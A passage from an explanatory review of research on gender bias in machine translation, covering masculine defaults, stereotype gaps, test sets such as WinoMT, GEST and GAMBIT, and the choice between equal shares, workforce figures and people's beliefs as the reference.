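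Now suppose that better-balanced training text adds 20 percentage points to the probability of "she" for every job. The system will write "she" for three quarters of the women's jobs and a quarter of the men's jobs. The feminine share rises to 50%, and the gap doubles to 50 points. The gap grows because the change pushes more women's jobs than men's jobs past the 50% mark. The system associates women with women's jobs no more strongly than before, since the two ranges of probabilities are still 20 points apart. Adding another 20 points would bring the feminine share to 87.5% and the gap back to 25 points. If the system instead picked pronouns at random according to its probabilities, the gap would be 20 points in all three cases.

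Manna and colleagues found signs inside three translation models that the masculine is the default unless other information overrides it. They identified attention heads (the components that let a model draw on other words in a text) that responded strongly to "he" or "she", and switched some of them off. In TowerInstruct, switching off four of the 1,024 heads changed the preferred Italian article from feminine to masculine in 74.3% of the tested sentences with "she", but from masculine to feminine in only 9.5% of those with "he". When a sentence contains no "she", the job title may be the only information that can override the default. That would explain why the few women in the output of a strongly masculine system tend to have stereotypical jobs.

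### What happened when one model saw equal numbers of women and men

Eluz and colleagues studied whether translation models handle rare feminine forms poorly mainly because the forms are rare or because of how the models split them into pieces, called tokens. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one, such as the Spanish *doctora*, tends to be split into several. The researchers looked at translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, using job titles that native speakers had translated in both genders. Feminine forms had more tokens than masculine ones, and forms that went against the stereotype had more than those that fitted it.

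Forms with more tokens also tended to be translated less accurately, although this correlation was significant only for German. After the researchers controlled for how often each form appeared in the training sample, they found no significant link between token count and accuracy in any of the three languages. The test could have missed a weak effect because it had only 45 to 67 pairs of job titles per language, so they also tried changing the model.

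They trained OpusMT, an open translation model, further on equal numbers of sentences of the form "He is the ..." and "She is the ...". They then tested it on WinoMT, Stanovsky and colleagues' set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of a person with a given job. Two scores from that work separate the biases. $\Delta G$ is the model's score on men minus its score on women, and $\Delta S$ is its score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus its score on anti-stereotypical ones. Ideally, both are zero.

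| Target language | $\Delta G$ before | $\Delta G$ after | $\Delta S$ before | $\Delta S$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9.6 | −2.9 | 12.5 | 21.5 |
| Spanish | 16.4 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Hebrew | 12.3 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 35.1 |

The balanced sentences reduced men's advantage in all three languages, and overall accuracy rose by two to five points. But in German and Spanish, the model relied more on stereotypes. Adding the gendered job titles to the model's vocabulary as whole tokens did not consistently improve the results further, and translation quality fell. Eluz and colleagues concluded that the training data mattered more than the tokens.

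The German change can be roughly split by type of job if the scores are treated as plain accuracies on groups of equal size. $\Delta G + \Delta S$ is then men's advantage over women in men's jobs, and $\Delta S - \Delta G$ is women's advantage over men in women's jobs. This is an approximation because the actual scores also take account of wrongly produced forms. By this estimate, men's advantage in men's jobs shrank slightly, from about 22 points to 19, while women's advantage in women's jobs grew from about 3 points to 24. The extra training therefore seems to have helped women mostly in jobs already stereotyped as female.

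In Hebrew, by the same calculation, men's advantage in men's jobs fell from about 53 points to 43, while women's advantage in women's jobs hardly changed. Training on sentences with equal numbers of "he" and "she" therefore reduced stereotyping in Hebrew but increased it in two other languages. The researchers retrained only the embedding layer, which holds the model's numerical representation of each token, so any associations between jobs and genders stored elsewhere in the model did not change.

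## How is stereotyping in translations measured?

Cho and colleagues had to read the Korean systems' output to find that Google's system made hairdressers feminine and engineers masculine. Reading the output is one of several methods that fit what Savoldi and colleagues call qualitative-oriented analysis. Researchers also sort jobs by stereotype and compare the groups, change one word in a sentence to see whether the gender in the translation changes, and test sentences about traits such as strength or tidiness.

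Most of these procedures still involve counting, but they give a breakdown by meaning instead of a single total.

### Where the labels for jobs come from

The most direct way to find out which jobs people regard as women's work is to ask them. Shinar published ratings in 1975, and Beggs and Doolittle (1993) collected new ones for 129 occupations from 72 male and 70 female college students. In both studies, the occupations formed a continuum from masculine to feminine. Anyone who wants to sort them into two groups must therefore decide where to divide the continuum and whether to leave out the jobs in the middle. The choice of raters also matters, because the women tended to see jobs as more neutral than the men did.

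Such labels go out of date. *Effects of demographic, experiential, and attitudinal factors on occupational sex stereotypes* (Podsakoff and MacKenzie, 1993) compared the ratings of 366 college students with Shinar's from 18 years earlier and found a significant difference. Women's perceptions had changed more than men's.

Workforce figures are easier to obtain and can serve as a substitute, because governments update them regularly. WinoBias and Winogender, two sets of English test sentences that Stanovsky and colleagues combined to make WinoMT, rely on such figures. But the share of women in a job can differ from people's image of the job, and Beggs and Doolittle concluded that the image may not depend on the actual percentages. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) also questions how well jobs from US labour statistics capture the stereotypes in English texts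 from around the world. Ciora and colleagues avoided a similar problem with their Turkish adjectives by using ratings from Turkish students.

Wrong labels usually make a system look less stereotyped than it is. Suppose that the feminine share is $a$ in women's jobs and $b$ in men's jobs, and that a fraction $e$ of the labels in each of two equal groups is wrong. If the mislabelled jobs behave like the others of their true kind, the measured gap is

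$$[(1-e)a + eb] - [(1-e)b + ea] = (1-2e)(a-b).$$

For a system with feminine shares of 60% and 2%, the true gap is 58 points. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured gap is 46 points, and if 25% are wrong, it is 29. The overall feminine share stays at 31% because calculating it requires no labels.

### Changing one word

Gonen and Webster (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, used sentences from a Reddit forum about careers instead of lists of jobs. They started with 29,330 sentences and kept the 4,016 that mention a single person without indicating gender. For each sentence, they used BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, to find ten replacements for the word that refers to the person. For example, "doctor" might become "nurse" while the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

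This gave them 40,160 pairs of sentences, which they translated into French, German, Spanish and Russian with Google Translate. Software then located the word for the person in each translation and identified its gender. Gonen and Webster looked for pairs in which the gender changed along with the word.

The software flagged between 592 and 1,012 pairs per language, or 1.5% to 2.5%. Many were false alarms, because some nouns have a fixed gender. The French *victime* is feminine even when the victim is a man, so replacing "victim" with "expert" can change the grammatical gender without changing anything about the person. Human annotators accepted only between a tenth and a third of the flagged pairs, which is less than 1% of all pairs. The published test set has 100 accepted pairs for each language except Russian, which has 59.

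The masculine default is probably the main reason so few pairs qualified. Among the pairs the software did not flag, the French translations had 685 masculine managers and one feminine manager, and 337 masculine teachers and no feminine ones.

Each accepted pair has one masculine and one feminine translation, so the feminine share of this part of the test set is always 50% and a frequency count would be uninformative. The useful information is which words are translated as masculine and which as feminine. Google Translate made "nurse" feminine in all 120 cases that Gonen and Webster list, across the four languages, and "secretary" feminine in all 70 cases in French, German and Spanish. The method also found "fighter", a word that lists of jobs tend to omit. Changing "a seasoned nurse" to "a seasoned fighter" made the person masculine in all four languages.

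One pair of Spanish translations shows the contrast between feminine teachers and masculine lecturers that Savoldi and colleagues use as an example of stereotyping. In the source text, the writer describes deciding to become a teacher and spending a year preparing for a master's degree in education. Google Translate translated "teacher" as the feminine *maestra*, but when the word was "lecturer", it used the masculine *profesor*.

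The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. In the accepted pairs, "teacher" was feminine in 29 of 33 Spanish translations and 7 of 10 German ones, but in only 1 of 8 French ones. Gonen and Webster give no totals for "lecturer". The Spanish figure also comes from sentences chosen because the gender changed, so it doesn't show that Google Translate used the feminine for 88% of all teachers.

### Traits and roles beyond jobs

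Job titles cover only a small part of what people believe about women and men. In *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) built a test set called GEST around 16 gender stereotypes. Seven are about women: that they are emotional and irrational; gentle, kind and submissive; empathetic and caring; neat and diligent; social; weak; and beautiful. The nine about men are that they are tough and rough, self-confident, professional, rational, providers, leaders, childish, sexual and strong.

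To choose these categories, the researchers held a workshop with five gender experts, collected more than 100 stereotypes from the literature and merged them into 16, which the experts then checked. Five professional translators each wrote about 50 English sentences per category, such as "I like when my hair shines" for beauty and "I am the manager of this company" for leadership. Members of the research team checked each sentence, at first without knowing its category, and kept 3,565 of 4,002.

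The sentences are all in the first person and don't indicate the speaker's gender, but a Slavic translation often has to. "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* in Slovak if the speaker is a man and *Som emotívna* if she is a woman. Pikuliak and colleagues translated the sentences into nine Slavic languages with Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and NLLB, an open translation model. Not every system offers every language, so there were 32 combinations of system and language. Software identified the speaker's gender in an average of 3,016 translations per combination. Speakers of the languages checked a sample and found that the software was right about 99% of the time.

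The researchers calculated the share of masculine translations for each category and averaged these shares over the women's categories ($p_f$) and the men's categories ($p_m$). They summarised each system with two scores:

$$f_s = p_m - p_f, \qquad f_m = \frac{p_m + p_f}{2}.$$

The stereotype rate, $f_s$, is calculated in the same way as the stereotype gap, but with kinds of sentence instead of kinds of job. The global masculine rate, $f_m$, is 1 minus the feminine share.

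Across all systems and languages, 86% of the translations in the men's categories were masculine, compared with 70% in the women's. The feminine share was therefore 22%, and the stereotype gap was 16 points. Systems that defaulted to masculine forms less often tended to have larger gaps. Many gaps were close to the upper limit $f_s = 2(1-f_m)$, which is reached when feminine forms appear only in sentences that fit a stereotype about women.

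The next table shows four of the 32 combinations, with figures converted from the masculine rates that Pikuliak and colleagues give for each category.

| System and target language | Feminine share, beauty | Feminine share, leadership | Feminine share, average | Stereotype gap (points) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Serbian | 10% | 3% | 5% | 4 | 10 |
| Google, Ukrainian | 36% | 2% | 10% | 10 | 21 |
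| Amazon, Ukrainian | 24% | 3% | 11% | 7 | 23 |
| Amazon, Russian | 86% | 27% | 57% | 21 | 86 |

Amazon's Serbian has the lowest feminine share and the smallest gap. Its Russian is the only one of the 32 combinations in which feminine translations outnumber masculine ones, but it has the largest gap of the four. Russian would therefore rank first of the four by the visibility of women and last by the stereotype gap. Pikuliak and colleagues recommend comparing stereotype rates mainly between systems with similar masculine rates. The two Ukrainian systems meet that condition, and Google's feminine forms are more concentrated in sentences about beauty than the other system's.

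The breakdown into 16 categories also shows where a category's label doesn't match the translations. Beauty was the most feminine category in 31 of the 32 combinations, and leadership and professionalism were the most masculine on average. But sentences in the category "men are sexual", such as "I like casual sex, no strings attached", came out on the feminine side. Pikuliak and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned from texts that sexualise women. Because the category counts as a stereotype about men, this result lowers the stereotype gap. Without this category, the gap for Amazon's Russian translations would be 25 points instead of 21.

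A system may also choose a gender based on the topic of a sentence rather than what the sentence says about it. To test this, the researchers selected 166 sentences that fit a stereotype about men but contain words such as "child" or "family". The systems translated 78% of these in the masculine, halfway between the figures for the men's and women's categories. Negation causes the same problem. "I did not let my emotions take over" belongs to a men's category, but a system might make the speaker a woman because the sentence mentions emotions. GEST can therefore detect an association between a topic and a gender more reliably than a stereotype about what women or men are like.

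In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) extended the set to 30 European languages, including English. They tested language models instead of translation systems, comparing the probabilities each model gave to the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence. They consistently found 13 of the 16 stereotypes across 24 models. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The similarity to the GEST translation results suggests that these associations are not unique to translation systems, but the probabilities don't show how often a user would see a stereotyped translation.

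Rowe and colleagues warn that the 16 categories may reflect the norms of English-speaking countries and miss local stereotypes. In Czech, for instance, the three models designed for European languages ranked sentences about childish men as more feminine than masculine. The sentences also came from Google Translate, which sometimes changed the gender of a speaker's romantic partner to make the couple heterosexual when the researchers specified that the speaker was a man or a woman. The software could then mistake the partner's gender for the speaker's.

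### What people find by reading

Frequency counts can't detect a loss of rank, as when the Italian *professoressa* was translated into English as "teacher". The same loss can occur with pairs of masculine and feminine nouns that differ in status. Savoldi and colleagues give the examples of the French *couturier* (fashion designer) and *couturière* (seamstress), and the English "governor" and "governess". Finding such cases requires someone who knows the connotations of both words, and is slower than running a script over thousands of sentences.

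People can also judge whether the source text left the gender open. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022), in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*, combined counting with this kind of judgement. They studied an English-to-Spanish version of OpusMT and its training texts. For each of 88 pairs of English and Spanish job titles, they took between 300 and 1,000 sentences from the training texts and counted the feminine and masculine forms in the Spanish. Then they had OpusMT translate the English sentences and counted the forms in its translations.

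Masculine forms were more common in the training texts for 86 of the 88 pairs. OpusMT increased the more common gender's share in all but three pairs. For bartenders (*camarera* or *camarero*), the feminine share fell from 12% in the training texts to 3% in the translations, while for nurses (*enfermera* or *enfermero*) it rose from 63% to 68%. The difference in feminine share between the two jobs therefore grew from about 52 percentage points to 65.

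Ondoño-Soler and Forcada suspected that the system chooses the more frequent gender when a sentence contains no clue to the gender. They took ten training sentences for each of five nouns (nurse, engineer, scientist, researcher and lawyer) and reversed the gender in the Spanish. Without mentioning the change, they asked five professional translators, ten translation graduates and a translation student whether the translation of the noun would be correct in at least one context. If so, the English sentence probably didn't determine the gender.

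After the researchers dropped one faulty sentence, 49 remained. At least half of the 16 participants accepted the reversed gender in 39 of them, but all 16 accepted it in only six, so the number of sentences counted as ambiguous depends heavily on how much agreement is required. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.26.

Spanish plurals may explain some of the disagreement. One test sentence said that *las científicas* regard a certain rise in sea level as inevitable. The feminine plural normally refers to a group of only women, so participants had to imagine a text specifically about female scientists. Some may have found that natural and others far-fetched.

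Ondoño-Soler and Forcada deliberately left social harm out of their study, and participants did not judge whether a translation was demeaning. They argue that a writer may use a Spanish masculine form for everybody while a reader takes it to mean only men, so the text alone doesn't determine what it conveys. Their results are good evidence that OpusMT amplifies imbalances in its training texts, but calling the amplified pattern harmful requires a further argument.

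### Whether an association is a harm

The translation of "fighter" as masculine in Gonen and Webster's results raises the same issue. Savoldi and colleagues mention this example in their 2021 survey and cite an objection from Blodgett's *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing* (2021). Blodgett writes that the existence of such correlations is "not sufficient to identify them as normatively undesirable". A system may associate fighters with men without harming anyone. A larger stereotype gap would mean a stronger association, but it wouldn't show what is wrong with that association.

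Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, had already found this step missing in much of the research. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, including eight on machine translation. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for their concern, and often cited system performance instead. The survey distinguishes stereotyping from "questionable correlations" between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group. Of the papers surveyed, 58 proposed techniques for measuring or reducing stereotyping, and 42 did so for questionable correlations.

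Savoldi and colleagues accept the objection and suggest meeting it by checking whether a statistical preference matches an association already known to be harmful, or whether it gives some users worse service. There is a stronger case for treating the link between women and nursing as harmful than the link between men and fighting, because researchers such as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues have explained how the nursing link could affect careers and pay, and who would be harmed. Their explanation may be disputed.

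Researchers can answer the objection without showing that a translation caused someone to lose a job. In their 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right, and they criticise papers that justify studying stereotypes by pointing to imagined effects on hiring. They ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why.

GEST partly does this. Pikuliak and colleagues chose their stereotypes before testing any system, and they explain why even a flattering stereotype can be a burden. The belief that women are neat and diligent, for example, often comes with the expectation that they will do the housework. But the reasoning is stronger for some categories than for others. It is easier to say what women lose if translations portray leaders as men than what anyone loses if they portray sociable people as women.

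### Flaws in the test sentences

A stereotype test needs both a well-chosen stereotype and sentences that express it. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett and colleagues examined four English test sets, two for language models (StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs) and two for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to (WinoBias and Winogender). Each test contrasts two sentences or two possible words. Four of the researchers listed possible flaws and looked for them in samples from each set.

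They found no flaws in 58% of the Winogender tests, 38% or 22% of the WinoBias tests (depending on the type of sentence), and 3% of the CrowS-Pairs tests. For StereoSet, the figures were 6% for one type of test and 0% for the other. Ignoring spelling, grammar and similar slips raises the share of acceptable tests only from 3% to 7% in CrowS-Pairs and from 58% to 59% in Winogender.

The more serious flaws concern what the tests measure. One StereoSet test, supposedly about race, begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, which gave the paper its title. Another test compares "caring" with "mean" as descriptions of a mother. Blodgett and colleagues object that this comparison can't detect the harmful belief, which is that mothers are more caring than fathers. In a WinoBias sentence, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. A preference for "he" may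 reflect a stereotype about labourers, one about strength, or both.

These are not translation tests, but WinoMT takes its sentences from WinoBias and Winogender. The criticism also applies to any single score that adds up unrelated stereotypes, because a reader can't tell which stereotypes produced it. Blodgett and colleagues note that the scores weight every test equally, however harmful or trivial its content.

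Pikuliak and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason for dividing GEST into named categories and reporting results for each one separately. Translating ambiguous sentences also avoids some of the problems with contrasting pairs, because researchers can observe which gender the system uses instead of inventing an opposite of each stereotype. They still have to write good sentences, and GEST contains some mistakes. One of its examples of rationality is "I didn't believe in astronomy", where the writer presumably meant astrology.

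Pikuliak and colleagues also compared GEST scores with WinoBias scores for 11 language models and found a correlation of 0.95. The two sets use very different sentences, so the agreement suggests that both detect some common tendency. But WinoBias is one of the sets that Blodgett and colleagues criticised, and the comparison included no translation systems.

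## Should translations be compared with equal shares, the workforce or people's beliefs?

In April 2020, Google Translate used "she" for 21% of the job titles in a Hungarian test. That is far below half, but women were also a minority in most of those jobs. Whether 21% shows a bias, and how large, depends on the distribution it is compared with.

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, removed job titles that reveal a gender and put 742 others into the *ő egy ...* template that Prates and colleagues had used for Hungarian. They translated the sentences with Google Translate's document function because its single-sentence translator by then offered both pronouns. They compared the resulting pronouns with the 2011 Hungarian census, American workforce figures from the same year, and a survey in which 1,000 Hungarian adults rated 100 of the jobs from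 very masculine to very feminine.

They included both countries because a translation system learns its associations from texts that may be about either society. They rejected equal shares, arguing that most occupations are not evenly split between women and men, so a system that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting the social world. They consider a system biased when it amplifies existing segregation.

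### The optimal translator

Prates and colleagues compared Google Translate's pronouns directly with workforce shares. Farkas and Németh consider that unfair, because a system that always translates a sentence the same way can't match those shares exactly. They instead compare Google Translate with the best such a system could do.

Suppose that 60% of the people in a job are women. If the system writes "she", it misrepresents the 40% who are men, which counts as 40 error points. If it writes "he", it gets 60. The optimal translator therefore writes "she", and its 40 points are the smallest possible error, $E_o$. With $E_t$ as the error of the system under test, the bias score is

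$$B = \frac{E_t - E_o}{E_o}.$$

A system that writes "he" for this job scores (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5, and one that writes "she" scores 0. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women, but Google Translate wrote "he" for them, which gives a score of (73 − 27)/27, or 1.7.

A system can score zero for every job and still stereotype. The optimal translator uses feminine forms for everyone in jobs where women are the majority and masculine forms for everyone in the rest. If those are also the jobs that people see as women's and men's work, its stereotype gap is 100 points. When the reference is people's beliefs, the gap is 100 points by definition, because the optimal translator follows the majority opinion about every job.

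The next table compares Google Translate's output with each reference. The last column is calculated from the other figures, using each reference in turn to define which jobs count as women's.

| Reference | Jobs with the "wrong" pronoun | "She" in women's jobs | "She" in men's jobs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35% | 33% | 14% | 19 |
| American workforce | 44% | 27% | 22% | 5 |
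| Hungarian beliefs (100 jobs) | 20% | 50% | 4.5% | 45 |

The rows cover slightly different jobs, so some of the variation may come from the job lists. But the differences are large. Google Translate hardly distinguished women's jobs from men's when they were classed by American employment, but distinguished them sharply when they were classed by Hungarian opinion. In all three rows, most of the wrong pronouns were "he" where the reference called for "she".

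Farkas and Németh also compared the translations of the 100 surveyed jobs with Hungarian employment data. By this measure the pronoun was wrong for 30% of the jobs, compared with 20% when the standard was people's beliefs. They concluded that the translations were closer to people's beliefs than to the employment data. They find this plausible because texts express beliefs, which change later than the workforce does. Only 20% of the respondents said they had based their ratings on the proportion of women and men in a job.

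The masculine default could also produce this result. Google Translate wrote "he" for 17 of the 34 jobs that respondents saw as feminine. Farkas and Németh had tried to include equal numbers of jobs dominated by women and by men, which would mean about 50 of each. A system that always wrote "he" would therefore be wrong for 34 jobs by people's beliefs and about 50 by employment, so it would look closer to people's beliefs without having learned anything about jobs. Google Translate made roughly 40% fewer errors than such a system by either reference. The comparison is good evidence that Hungarians associate more jobs with men than the census supports, but weaker evidence about what Google Translate had learned.

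### Why the likelier form can't reproduce a 70/30 split

Suppose a system has learned that a nurse in an ambiguous sentence has a 70% chance of being a woman. If it always picks the more likely form, it makes the nurse feminine in every such sentence, not in 70% of them. It would do the same if the probability were 55% or 99%. The feminine share for a job can fall between 0% and 100% only if the wording of some sentences moves the probability across 50%, and nothing ensures that this happens in exactly 30% of sentences.

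The overall share of feminine forms can hide mismatches in individual jobs. Suppose a system always uses the gender of the majority in each job. If women make up 70% of workers in half of the jobs and 30% in the other half, the system uses feminine forms for half of all people. This matches the workforce overall, but the share for every job is off by 30 percentage points. If women make up 40% of workers in every job, the same system never uses a feminine form.

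Choosing forms at random according to the probabilities would reproduce the split but suit fewer of the people concerned. For example, 100 ambiguous sentences about real people in a job might refer to 70 women and 30 men. A translation is mismatched when its form doesn't fit the person the writer had in mind.

| Rule for choosing the form | Women made masculine | Men made feminine | Total mismatches |
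|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier form | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| At random, 70% feminine | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Coin toss | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Always choosing the more likely form causes the fewest mismatches, but here they all affect men. In a job with 70 men and 30 women, they would all affect women. "Matching the workforce" can therefore mean either guessing correctly for as many people as possible or using masculine and feminine forms in the same proportions as men and women in the job, and these two aims are incompatible.

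Researchers sometimes impose this behaviour on a system to make a test repeatable. Murillo and colleagues set the temperature of most of their language models to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. They point out that people typically use these models at higher temperatures, so the test doesn't show the variety that users would see.

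### What each reference assumes

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging a system's choices: normative correctness, which is agreement with an ideal, and predictive accuracy, which is agreement with facts. They use equal shares as the ideal and employment statistics as the facts. They credit the distinction to *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022), a philosophical paper about language technology.

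Deery and Bailey imagine a camera that blurs anything morally objectionable. If it blurred a robber's face, the picture would be less accurate and the police would lose useful evidence. They argue that language models raise a similar dilemma, because leaving biases in a model risks spreading them, while removing them can destroy information that is accurate or even ethically useful. They generally prefer to leave the model alone and correct its output.

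How well this applies to translation depends on what the output should be accurate about. For Deery and Bailey, a language model is descriptively accurate if it reflects how people use words, which can differ from who has which job. A system could reproduce the pronouns that writers use for nurses and still be far from the share of women in nursing. And a sentence that leaves gender ambiguous contains no fact about gender that a translation could preserve or obscure.

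One argument for equal shares is that if the source favours neither gender, a system has no reason in the text to mention men more often. Equal shares also don't turn past discrimination into a standard, and they are the same in every country and year. The main objection is that they ignore useful knowledge. Choosing genders by coin toss would turn half of all midwives into men, and most of the midwives translated that way would have to correct the text. One must also specify whether the shares should be equal overall or within each job. A system that sorts people by stereotype can produce equal shares overall, but not within each job.

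Workforce shares give a better guess than equal shares about the gender of an unknown midwife. They also show when a system exaggerates an existing imbalance. But researchers have to choose which workforce to use. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compare French translations with jobs in France, though people also speak French elsewhere, and Farkas and Németh found a different error rate for each country. The people mentioned in texts may also differ from the workforce, and the mix may vary between novels, news reports and job advertisements.

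Another difficulty is that the workforce changes. As women enter more occupations, a system that doesn't change will match the workforce less closely, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues say this is already happening. They also argue that translations influence hiring and career choices. If so, the workforce is not an independent standard, because biased translations would help produce the employment figures that later make them look accurate.

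People's beliefs are useful for finding out where a pattern comes from, but they make a poor target. The closer a system's choices are to beliefs about women's and men's jobs, the more it stereotypes, so a smaller distance is usually worse, whereas a smaller distance from equal shares or the workforce is at least arguably better. Farkas and Németh describe the bias as much lower when they use the survey as the reference, but the same agreement with the survey produces the 45-point gap in the table above.

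### Six systems and 436 occupations

To compare systems with either of their standards, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues devised a score called GRAPE (Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs). If $p$ is the share of translations with a given gender and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that gender's share in the reference distribution, then

$$\text{GRAPE} = \frac{p - p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Each gender has its own score. A score of 0 means the system uses that gender's form as often as the reference predicts, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means never.

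Their test set, GAMBIT, contains 9,805 English texts that mention someone's job without revealing the person's gender. It covers all 436 occupations at the most detailed level of the International Labour Organization's classification, with about 22 texts for each. The texts are short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. The researchers first searched more than 250,000 existing texts but found suitable examples for only 43 occupations, so they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the texts. Experts in gender studies and sociology then checked them.

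They translated the texts into French and Greek with Google Translate, three open translation models (M2M100 and two sizes of NLLB) and two language models (EuroLLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Claude also identified the gender of each job in the translations. In a separate test on texts of known gender, it got both the job and the gender right in 98.3% of French texts and 99.5% of Greek ones. The systems kept the gender ambiguous in fewer than 15% of cases on average, and GRAPE leaves these cases out.

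All six systems strongly favoured masculine forms. On average, they used only one gender for 293 of the 436 occupations, even though the texts about each occupation differed in format and content. One gender accounted for more than 80% of the translations in 374 occupations, and only about 30 occupations had a reasonably even mix. One would expect this from systems that nearly always choose the more likely form, and it means that very few occupations could have matched a 70/30 split in the workforce.

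The reference made little difference to the overall French scores, because men make up only about 51% of the French workforce reference. M2M100's masculine score was 0.94 with equal shares and 0.90 with the workforce. In Greek, where men make up about 57% of the workforce reference, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.71. The reference can matter much more for individual jobs. Most systems made secretaries masculine in over 80% of their French translations, although more than 90% of secretaries in France were women in 2023. A masculine share of 80% gives a score of 0.6 with equal shares, but 7 with a workforce that is 10% male.

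These systems' masculine translations of "secretary" show bias by either standard. They also don't fit a simple account of stereotyping, which would predict feminine translations. The masculine default was apparently stronger than the stereotype for this job.

### A stronger masculine skew with a smaller gap

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues don't report a stereotype gap, but one can calculate it from their tables. They used Shinar's ratings from 1975 to identify stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine occupations, and they give each system's masculine score for each group with equal shares as the reference. Since $p_{\text{ref}}$ is then 0.5, the masculine share is

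$$p_m = \frac{1 + \text{GRAPE}}{2},$$

and the feminine share is $1 - p_m$. M2M100's score of 0.94 for the whole test set, for example, means that 97% of its gendered French translations were masculine and 3% were feminine. The table applies the same calculation to all six systems.

| System (French) | Feminine share, all jobs | Feminine share, men's jobs | Feminine share, women's jobs | Stereotype gap (points) |
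|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 3% | 2.5% | 29% | 26.5 |
| Google Translate | 4% | 2% | 45.5% | 43.5 |
| NLLB, smaller model | 4% | 2% | 46.5% | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.5% | 2.5% | 61.5% | 59 |
| EuroLLM | 7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 52 |
| NLLB, larger model | 17% | 10.5% | 59.5% | 49 |

M2M100 is the worst of the six systems for the visibility of women but has the smallest stereotype gap. Claude 3.5 has about twice M2M100's share of feminine forms and more than twice its stereotype gap. Both systems produce 2.5% feminine forms for men's jobs, so the whole difference between their gaps comes from women's jobs. Anyone who chose Claude 3.5 to make women more visible would mostly get more women in jobs like nursing and midwifery.

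Some pairs of systems can be compared without such a choice. The larger NLLB model has a higher feminine share than Claude 3.5 and a smaller gap, because it sometimes uses feminine forms for men's jobs. Its advantage is clearer in Greek, where it has a feminine share of 21% and a gap of 30.5 points, compared with 4% and 50.5 points for Claude 3.5.

These gaps are more than twice the overall feminine share. They can be this large because only a small part of the 436 occupations have strongly feminine ratings, and most systems translated neutral jobs much as they did men's jobs. If the list were half women's jobs and half men's jobs, the gap could not exceed twice the overall share. In French, M2M100 used feminine forms for 1.5% of the people in neutral jobs, and even the larger NLLB model did so for only 16.5%.

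The researchers also tested whether the translations follow beliefs more closely than employment. They correlated each system's feminine score with Shinar's ratings and with the share of women in the workforce, across 59 groups of occupations. The correlation with the ratings was higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and language and equal in the other. For Claude 3.5 in French, the correlation was 0.69 with the ratings and 0.63 with the workforce share.

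This is better evidence than the error rates of Farkas and Németh, because a correlation doesn't improve just because a system translates more people as masculine. It is still not strong evidence, since the differences are small (0 to 0.13) and the 12 results are not independent. The systems translated the same texts and often agreed. It is striking, though, that American students' opinions from 1975 predicted French and Greek translations at least as well as recent employment in France and Greece did.

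### Accuracy and stereotyping in the same correlation

Murillo and colleagues used correlation as their main measure for translations from Basque. They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences covering 78 jobs. Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. For each job, Murillo and colleagues compared the share of feminine translations with the share of women in July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

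In Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, $r = 0.49$, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.19. The small and large versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model, had 0.07 and 0.22. Those of Latxa, a version of Llama trained further for Basque, had 0.27 and 0.41. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 78 jobs. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.64 for GPT-5 and just below 0 to 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.

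Murillo and colleagues ask whether translations reinforce stereotypes or reflect actual employment, and they treat a higher correlation as better alignment with the labour market. On that view, GPT-5 is the most accurate system, and training on Basque made Llama more sensitive to local conditions. But a higher correlation also means that a system more consistently reserves feminine forms for jobs with many women. Those are largely the jobs people see as women's work, so the same result can indicate stereotyping. Latxa may have learned from Basque texts which jobs their writers associate with women.

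A system free of stereotypes would do badly on this measure. If it chose forms by tossing a coin, the small differences between jobs would be random, and their correlation with employment would be close to zero. Low correlations are therefore ambiguous too. Claude Sonnet 4's correlation of 0.19 could result from weak stereotypes, from a masculine default that suppresses them, or from associations that don't match Basque employment.

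The correlation coefficient also does not measure the overall level. Suppose women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the posts in three jobs. The three hypothetical systems in the table all correlate perfectly with those figures.

| System | Feminine share in each job | Average feminine share | Difference between first and last job (points) | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all masculine | 1%, 5%, 9% | 5% | 8 | 1 |
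| Same as the workforce | 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% | 80 | 1 |
| Nearly equal shares | 46%, 50%, 54% | 50% | 8 | 1 |

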